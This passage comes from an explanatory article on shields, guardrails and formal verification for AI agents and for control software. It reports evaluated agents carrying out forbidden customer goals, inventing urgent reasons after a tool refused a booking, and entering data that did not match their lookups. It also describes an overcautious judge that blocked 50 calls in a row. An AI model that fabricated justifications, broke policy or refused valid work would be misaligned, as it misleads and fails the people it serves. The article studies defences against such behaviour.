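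When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and passes the record and the rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If some continuation can still satisfy the rules, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards it and has the language model try again. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver can't reach an answer. After a limited number of attempts, Agent-C records an error instead.

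Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows leaves at least one way to comply with the rules, and that every run that ends normally has complied. A run can end with an error if the agent stops before making a call that an "After" rule requires. Agent-C can detect the missing call, but it does not force the agent to make it.

The solver checks whether compliance is logically possible, which is weaker than checking that the agent can achieve it whatever the tools do. Rules also can't refer to the results of future calls. Under a rule that the agent must close every file it opens, an attempt to close a file therefore counts as compliance even if it fails.

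The researchers tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, with another language model playing the customer. The table gives results for two of the five models, averaged over three trials. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed, alone | Completed, with Agent-C |
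|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In another 17 retail tasks, the customer had a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's order. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 23.5% of these runs and carried out the harmful goal in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it followed the rules in every run and never carried out the harmful goal.

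Blocking does not appear to reduce task success, but this is partly because of the scoring. An agent that finishes a task by breaking a rule gets no credit, so the table doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have finished without the rules. In one comparison, using Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, Agent-C completed 35.8% of tasks, while AgentSpec, another rule-based system, completed 38.7% but followed the rules in only 79.3% of runs. With this model, the ordinary tasks also took 44% longer under Agent-C than with no safeguards.

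The 100% figures follow from the theorems, so they mainly show that the software works as designed. They don't show that the formal rules match the company's written policy. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into formal rules. With the translated rules, a small agent, Qwen3-8B, again complied every time and completed as many tasks as before. This is encouraging evidence from a single test.

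Some rules also depend on what the agent reports. When the policy requires the customer's explicit approval, the agent calls a tool that records it. The solver can check that the agent made this call, but not that the customer agreed.

### Advice as well as blocking

An agent told only that a call is forbidden may try it again or give up. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) tested AgentSpec on a task in which a user without an urgent reason asked for a business-class flight, which the company's manual forbade. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in 5 of those the agent then booked nothing. Without a safeguard, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool refused them. In another task, a language-model judge wrongly required the user's confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row.

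MENTOR therefore suggests an allowed call whenever it blocks one. Its rules have two parts. Formulas in temporal logic cover the order of calls and the duties that the agent must complete, while separate constraints cover the details of each call, such as the travel class. For a trip from x to y, the formulas might be

no booking from x to y until a distance check from x to y
always (distance from x to y below 500 km → no flight booking from x to y afterwards)
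eventually: a successful booking from x to y

The system tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

Before any run, MENTOR turns the formulas into a graph in which the agent's calls alternate with the tools' possible results. At each position, it marks calls that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. During the run, it tracks the agent's position in the graph and uses a solver to check the details of each call.

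Suppose the agent tries to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago straight away. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests a distance check, which returns 700 km. The agent then tries to book business class without an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks this too and suggests the same flight in economy. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing until it has made a successful booking.

In the main experiments, however, MENTOR stopped enforcing this last rule after 25 calls, so an agent could then finish with its duties incomplete. Enforcement of the "eventually" formula needs a practical limit like this because the agent might otherwise go on forever without booking anything.

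With some models, MENTOR can also intervene while the agent is writing a call. It gives zero probability to words that would lead only to forbidden calls and raises the probability of words that lead to useful calls. It still checks the finished call, because a combination of individually acceptable details may be forbidden.

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times. The table shows, for four groups of tasks from one benchmark, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded.

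| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR helped some small models much more. On banking tasks from another benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B on its own never succeeded in all five attempts at a task, but with MENTOR it did so on 76% of tasks.

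The shield may also have made some tasks impossible to complete. With GPT-5.4 mini, the share of Sneaky Sasquatch tasks on which at least one of the five runs succeeded fell from 95% to 86%. The same measure fell slightly for both models on the airline tasks. These drops could be due to chance, but a mistaken rule would also cause them, because it would block the same task in every run.

MENTOR uses a group of language models to translate the manual into formal rules and test the translation on example runs. Anand and colleagues say that these tests do not prove the rules correct. The small model Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the operations tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and on 34% when a Claude Sonnet model wrote them.

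Another model, the labeler, turns the user's request and any free-text tool results into facts that the rules can use. If it labels a 300 km trip as longer than 500 km, MENTOR will permit a forbidden flight. Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, but on only 2% to 7% when the labeler was one of five open models without special training. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference.

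The researchers also found that one of their benchmarks counted some runs with violations as successes. In its patient-registration tasks, agents had to look up information, such as a patient's insurance status, and enter it in a registration form. The simulated registration tool ignored what the agent entered and returned the correct stored result, and the benchmark checked only that result. Of the runs counted as successes for unshielded Qwen3-8B, 68% had entries that did not match the lookups. With MENTOR, no successful run had such a mismatch, because one of its rules compared the entries with the lookups before registration.

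### Estimating whether an unfinished run will be safe

Formal rules only work for events that a program can recognise, which excludes many hazards in ordinary text. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, instead use the probability that a text will turn out safe. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The value of an unfinished text is

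V = P(the finished text is safe | the text so far)

assuming that the model continues as it normally would. Before the model writes each token, the method removes every option that would bring V below a threshold c. The remaining options keep their relative probabilities.

The value V depends on what could still happen in a run, whereas the estimates in *TRACES* judged whether the run had been safe so far. If a controller sets both valves by tossing a coin, nothing has gone wrong after it opens the feed, but V is 0.5 because half the possible vent settings are hazardous. With c at 0.4, the method allows either feed setting and then removes the mismatched vent setting, whose value is 0, so every run is safe.

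With c at 0.6, the method removes both feed settings, because each has a value of 0.5. This leaves nothing to choose, although two safe runs exist. A shield would allow both settings, because it depends on what the controller could still do, not what it would normally do. If the values are exact and V is at least c at the start, the method never runs out of options. V is the average of the values after each possible next token, so at least one of those values must be at least as high as V.

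Einbinder and colleagues prove that the chance of a safe result is at least c from every point the method reaches. With exact values, any positive c also rules out unsafe endings, because a finished text has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. This second guarantee no longer holds if an action has random effects. With c at 0.9, an agent could take a step with a 5% chance of causing an explosion, provided the rest of the run was safe.

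They also limit how often the method interferes with texts that would have been safe anyway. If the model is safe with probability p on every prompt, the share of safe texts whose value ever drops below c is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

For a model that is safe 99% of the time, this limit is about 1% when c is 0.5 and 9% when c is 0.9. When c is 0.99, the limit reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

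In practice, nobody knows the exact values, so a trained classifier must estimate them. The limit on needless interference may then fail, but the researchers can restore it by adjusting c on a separate set of safe texts. This adjustment does not limit how many hazards the method misses. For example, if the classifier gives an unsafe ending a value of 0.95, the method lets it through at a threshold of 0.9.

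## How a reward threshold differs from a verified safety property

When a run passes a threshold, we learn something about that run. Formal verification aims to show that every behaviour a model of the system allows satisfies a stated property φ. With M for the model, the two claims are

threshold: S(τ) ≥ θ
verification: every τ that M allows satisfies φ

Passing a reward threshold shows that at least one safe run exists, whereas a verified safety property holds in every run the model allows. For example, a controller that sets each valve by coin toss passes in the half of its runs where the settings match. Those passes are correct, but the controller can't be verified, because the model also allows runs where the settings differ. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, similarly distinguishes tests, which show that something exists, such as a bug, from proofs, which cover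 all cases.

Now suppose the controller always tries to match the valves, but the vent jams in one run in a million. The controller's average score is almost perfect, but it fails verification if the model includes jams, because every run the model allows must be safe. If the engineers assumed that the vent never jams, they can prove the controller safe, but it will still fail in one run in a million.

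A score can also rank the safe runs, which a proof of φ does not do. But the engineers need to prove φ only once, and the proof applies to future runs as long as the model is accurate.

The two claims also fail for different reasons. A threshold misleads people when a run's score is wrong, and a proof misleads them when φ doesn't mean what they intended. For example, an engineer could write a valid proof that a controller obeys the inverted valve rule.

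The claims coincide if sequences that satisfy φ are exactly those that score θ or more, and someone shows that even the lowest-scoring run in the model passes:

minimum of S(τ) over all τ that M allows ≥ θ

This is easy for the valve controller with its blocker. The automaton can be at "ready", "feed open" or "feed shut", and the blocker allows four moves between these nodes. None of the four leads to "failed", so the worst step in any run scores at least 0. Checking these four moves therefore covers all 2¹⁰⁰ permitted runs of 100 cycles, as well as longer runs.

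### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic from yes-or-no conditions, such as whether valve settings match, to quantities such as pressure, which can be close to a limit or far from it. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the pressure is below 10 bar", and its operators can have time limits, such as "always during the next five minutes".

A robustness score measures how firmly a signal satisfies a formula. In 2009, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined it as the amount by which the signal could change before the formula stopped being true. In 2010, Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler gave rules for calculating a score directly from the formula:

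| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| x is below L | L − x |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| always A | the lowest score of A at any time |
| eventually A | the highest score of A at any time |

Suppose the pressure in a vessel must always stay below 10 bar, but the reaction requires it to exceed 9 bar at some point. A gauge gives one reading per minute.

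| Minute | Pressure (bar) | Margin below 10 | Margin above 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | −2 |

"Always below 10" scores 0.4, the lowest number in its column, and "Eventually above 9" scores 0.6, the highest in its column. The two requirements together score 0.4.

Averaging the margins would be misleading here. The four margins below 10 bar average 2.35, but a run with readings of 6, 10.5, 6 and 6 bar has a higher average margin, 2.875, even though it exceeds the limit. Its robustness score is −0.5. In an example from *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), two robot movements score 0.1 and −0.05. The second score is negative because the robot enters a region it must always avoid.

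For "always below L", it is easy to prove that a positive score implies satisfaction. The score is

ρ = minimum over t of (L − x(t))

If ρ is positive, then L − x(t) ≥ ρ > 0 at every reading t, so x(t) is below L at every reading.

*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states the theorem that, for any formula, a positive score implies satisfaction and a negative score implies violation. The theorem does not apply to a score of exactly 0, which papers treat differently. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) counts a basic statement with a margin of 0 as true, while *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) requires a positive margin. This difference does not matter if θ is above 0, and coverage, which had to be assumed for most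 of the scores in earlier sections, then follows from the theorem.

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) notes that the calculated score also never overstates how much the signal could change without changing the verdict. If the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 bar, a score of 0.4 means the true pressure was at most 9.7 bar at every reading. But the score can be too low. "The pressure is below 10 bar, or it is at least 10 bar" is always true, yet it scores only 0.4 at 9.6 bar.

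### Between readings and in other runs

The proof covers four readings from one run, but the vessel has to stay below 10 bar at every moment. If the pressure can change by up to 3 bar per minute, it could have risen to 10.3 bar and come down again between the readings of 8 and 9.6.

In general, if readings are Δ minutes apart and the pressure changes by at most c bar per minute, it can rise by at most

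cΔ/2

above the higher of two neighbouring readings. With a reading every minute, that is 1.5 bar, so a score of 0.4 cannot rule out a breach. With a reading every ten seconds, it is 0.25 bar. A score of 0.4 is then enough, even after allowing another 0.1 bar for the gauge.

However, a list of readings can't establish that the limit of 3 bar per minute holds for the plant. The limit is a small model of how the plant behaves, and any guarantee about future runs or moments that weren't measured needs a model.

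With a fuller model, engineers can use the same score for verification. *Contract-Based Decomposition* expresses robustness as a set of inequalities that a computer can solve. Engineers can add inequalities that describe how the plant behaves, treat the signal as unknown, and have a solver search for the lowest-scoring signal the plant could produce. If the lowest score is positive, every signal the model allows stays below the limit.

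### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach guaranteed safe AI when it is applied to AI systems, and build it from the world model, specification and verifier mentioned earlier. The world model lets the verifier check whether the pressure ever exceeds 10 bar. Without that model, the verifier could check only the AI's outputs, such as whether a command to shut the vent ever follows one to open the feed.

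The world model can list what people might do without giving probabilities, and the proof must then hold for all of those actions. For example, the model could include an operator pressing any button at any time.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers range from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound on the probability of failure with a proof short enough for people to read. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary testing, and only levels 8 to 10 count as strong. Accepting an agent because its test runs passed a threshold would be level 1 or 2. Specifications have a separate scale from 0 to 7, on which written instructions that a language model interprets are level 2.

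Bounded reward functions are a special case of specifications, which need an upper limit so that an agent can satisfy them in full.

An upper limit on the score does not by itself ensure that an agent will stop. Suppose an agent that makes x tonnes scores 1 − 1/x. The score always stays below 1, so a requirement to score 1 would keep the agent producing forever. A threshold of 0.99 solves this, because the agent reaches it at 100 tonnes.

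Specifications can also include requirements that rewards typically cannot express, such as hyperproperties, which compare several runs. An example is the requirement that two loan applicants who differ only in nationality get the same decision. Detecting a violation requires comparing two applications, so no threshold on individual runs can enforce it.

A proof is only as reliable as its world model. If the model has an error probability ε of 0.001 per step, the earlier (1 − ε)ⁿ estimate gives about 37% confidence that it is right throughout 1,000 steps. For 99% confidence, ε must be at most about 0.00001. The real chance of safety may be higher, since the model can be wrong without anything dangerous happening.

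### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Some alignment researchers doubt that verifying safety properties against a world model is practical. Suppose an AI writes software, and the specification forbids hidden security flaws. If the world model can't distinguish a subtle flaw from harmless code, a cautious verifier has to reject all code. A model that can distinguish them may need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI itself.

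The sceptics also expect the facts that matter for safety to depend on almost everything else, which would make predicting only those facts no easier than predicting the rest. If the model is slow to run, proving anything about its predictions may also be impractical. Another complaint is that the proposal merely restates the problem, because it describes a safe system without committing to a way to build one.

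Joar Skalse, who helped write the proposal, replied that the model has to predict only the quantities in the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Engineers already use such models to prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, or that a program will finish within a fixed time without predicting what its users will type. Verifying that an AI will never copy itself to an external computer might likewise need only a modest model.

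His main example is a chess program that must not lose within n moves. People could play against it and correct any losses they find, but they may overlook a winning strategy. Alternatively, developers could train a second network to predict the rules of chess, which are much easier to learn than good play, and use statistics to estimate how often its predictions are wrong. They could then prove that the chess program cannot lose within n moves under those learned rules. During a real game, they could compare each prediction with what happens and, if they differ, stop the program or switch it to a safe mode.

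Skalse acknowledged that this would not be an absolute proof, since the learned rules will probably contain errors and the chess program might exploit those errors. The proof could also be very long. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a brute-force proof would have to cover about 24 million lines of play for five moves and more than 10²⁹ for twenty. Longer guarantees would need proofs that treat many positions at once, as the check of four valve moves did.

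The chess example shows that a model can be much simpler than the agent it helps to check. But chess has a short, complete set of rules, and the sceptics are mainly concerned about tasks without one. Skalse's engineering examples have the same limitation. He suggested that a detailed model of the human body might one day make it possible to prove that a drug is safe to swallow. That would be stronger evidence for his view, but he offered it only as a hope.

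### Bounds on harm when the true model is unknown

Bengio and colleagues address a related difficulty, which is that several world models, or theories, may fit the data but disagree about the risk of an action. They imagine a committee whose members each hold one theory. The average of their risk estimates can be too low if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safe as long as some member holds the correct theory, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action.

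Their bounds therefore take account of how plausible each theory is. Suppose there are three theories about an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average estimate is the sum of the products, about 2.8%. The first bound instead uses the estimate from the theory with the largest product, which is B's 20%. Bengio and colleagues prove that once there is enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. It also requires independent observations from a fixed source, and an agent's observations usually depend on its own earlier actions.

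Another bound does not require independence. It is the highest chance of harm under any theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With α at 5%, A and B meet this condition and the bound is 20%. Lowering α to 0.5% adds C and raises the bound to 90%.

This bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The team's game with exploding actions started with 1,024 equally probable theories, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. With such a low α, even very implausible theories count, which is why the guardrail described earlier blocked almost everything at low settings.

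With larger values of α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, large values of α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so an overall accuracy figure would have hidden the most serious errors.

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among those considered and that someone can calculate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list approximation errors as an open problem, because an agent might learn to exploit mistakes in the risk estimates. Another open problem is how to limit needless caution. They suggest using a mentor, as Ebtekar and Cohen's later design does.

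Even if everything works, the result is weaker than verifying a whole system. It is a statement about a single action, such as "with 95% probability, this action has at most a 20% chance of causing harm", and each new action needs a new calculation.

### Software proofs in 2026

Verification has recently advanced rapidly for software, where engineers can define exactly what each processor instruction does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs have historically taken experts years.

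The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a property of the compiled program, and Claude then proved it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. For any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

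According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines. People don't have to read them, because the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program, checks every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory, and they assume that Linux behaves as modelled. They cover the functions that the tests call, in the way the tests call them. A library could satisfy all of this and still return wrong answers. Claude also proved that one piece of software, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, follows its published standard.

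Other teams have extended this kind of work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing a user's current keys does not expose earlier messages. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Both projects, like Anthropic's, verify the compiled machine code, so a compiler error cannot undermine the result.

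Each proof still depends on material that people have to trust. For Signal, about 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the processor's behaviour. A mistake in those 26,000 lines could make the proofs irrelevant to the real app. People also have to trust the software that runs the verified program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified Lean version of zlib with generated inputs and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that runs every Lean program. The proof did not cover the runtime.

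A proof can also be correct but establish almost nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about AI-written proofs: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proved property refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures what people wanted. Software can answer the first two. But if the specification counts every number as valid, any program that returns a number meets it. A score that gives every run full marks has the same defect. A proof is also empty if the model allows no behaviour, just as it is trivially true that a threshold no run can reach never accepts a hazardous run.

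In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the model and the specification. Their example is a developer who asked Claude to formalise some of Anthropic's own software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They argue that this is an excellent way to find bugs but does not yet show that the code is correct. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified software" and always name the proved properties instead.

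These advances make it realistic for developers to prove that the program scoring a threshold reward calculates its score correctly, or that a blocker never lets a forbidden command through. The projects don't settle the dispute over world models, because the sceptics already accepted that ordinary verification tools can check code. They also don't prove what a neural network will do, or what its actions will cause outside the computer.

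### From a threshold to a verified property

Suppose an engineer has a threshold on the pressure score and wants a guarantee for every run. This takes several steps:

1. State φ in terms of the hazard itself. "The pressure stays below 10 bar at every moment" still applies if ice blocks a pipe, while a rule about valve settings doesn't detect the ice.
2. Prove that a run with a score above θ satisfies φ, with θ high enough to cover gauge errors and the gaps between readings.
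3. Write a model that allows everything the plant and the controller might do.
4. Prove that every run the model allows scores above θ, or prove φ for those runs directly.
5. Check that the model allows some useful runs, and that φ rejects known accidents.
6. Prove that the compiled control program behaves as the model says.
7. While the plant is running, check whether the model's assumptions still hold.

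Steps 3 and 4 can be short. Suppose a heater drives the reaction. Every ten seconds, the controller reads the gauge and turns the heater off if it shows 9 bar or more, and on otherwise. In the model, each run starts at 9 bar or less, the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 bar, and the pressure rises by at most 3 bar per minute with the heater on and not at all with it off.

The pressure then never exceeds 9.6 bar. Suppose it is at most 9.6 at one reading. If the gauge shows 9 or more, the heater turns off and the pressure cannot rise before the next reading. If the gauge shows less than 9, the true pressure is below 9.1, and ten seconds of heating add at most 0.5, so it stays below 9.6. Either way, the pressure is at most 9.6 at the next reading and at every moment in between. The same reasoning applies from each reading to the next, so the limit holds for runs of any length.

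A threshold score of 0.4 means that one run stayed within this margin at each reading. The proof shows that every run does, including between readings, if the model is right. But if the reaction produces its own heat, the pressure could keep rising with the heater off. The proof would still be valid, but its model would not describe this vessel.

A monitor could detect some such errors. With the heater off, the gauge reading should rise by at most 0.2 bar over ten seconds, which is the most that gauge errors could produce. A larger rise means the model is wrong, and the controller could then open an emergency valve. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for self-driving cars, with monitors that check the model's assumptions and a backup system that meets a smaller set of core safety requirements.

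The backup has its own assumptions, for example that the emergency valve works and opens in time. The engineer also has to trust the gauge, the processor and the proof checker. None of these steps can establish that the vessel is safe at 9.9 bar, or that pressure is the only thing that could go wrong.
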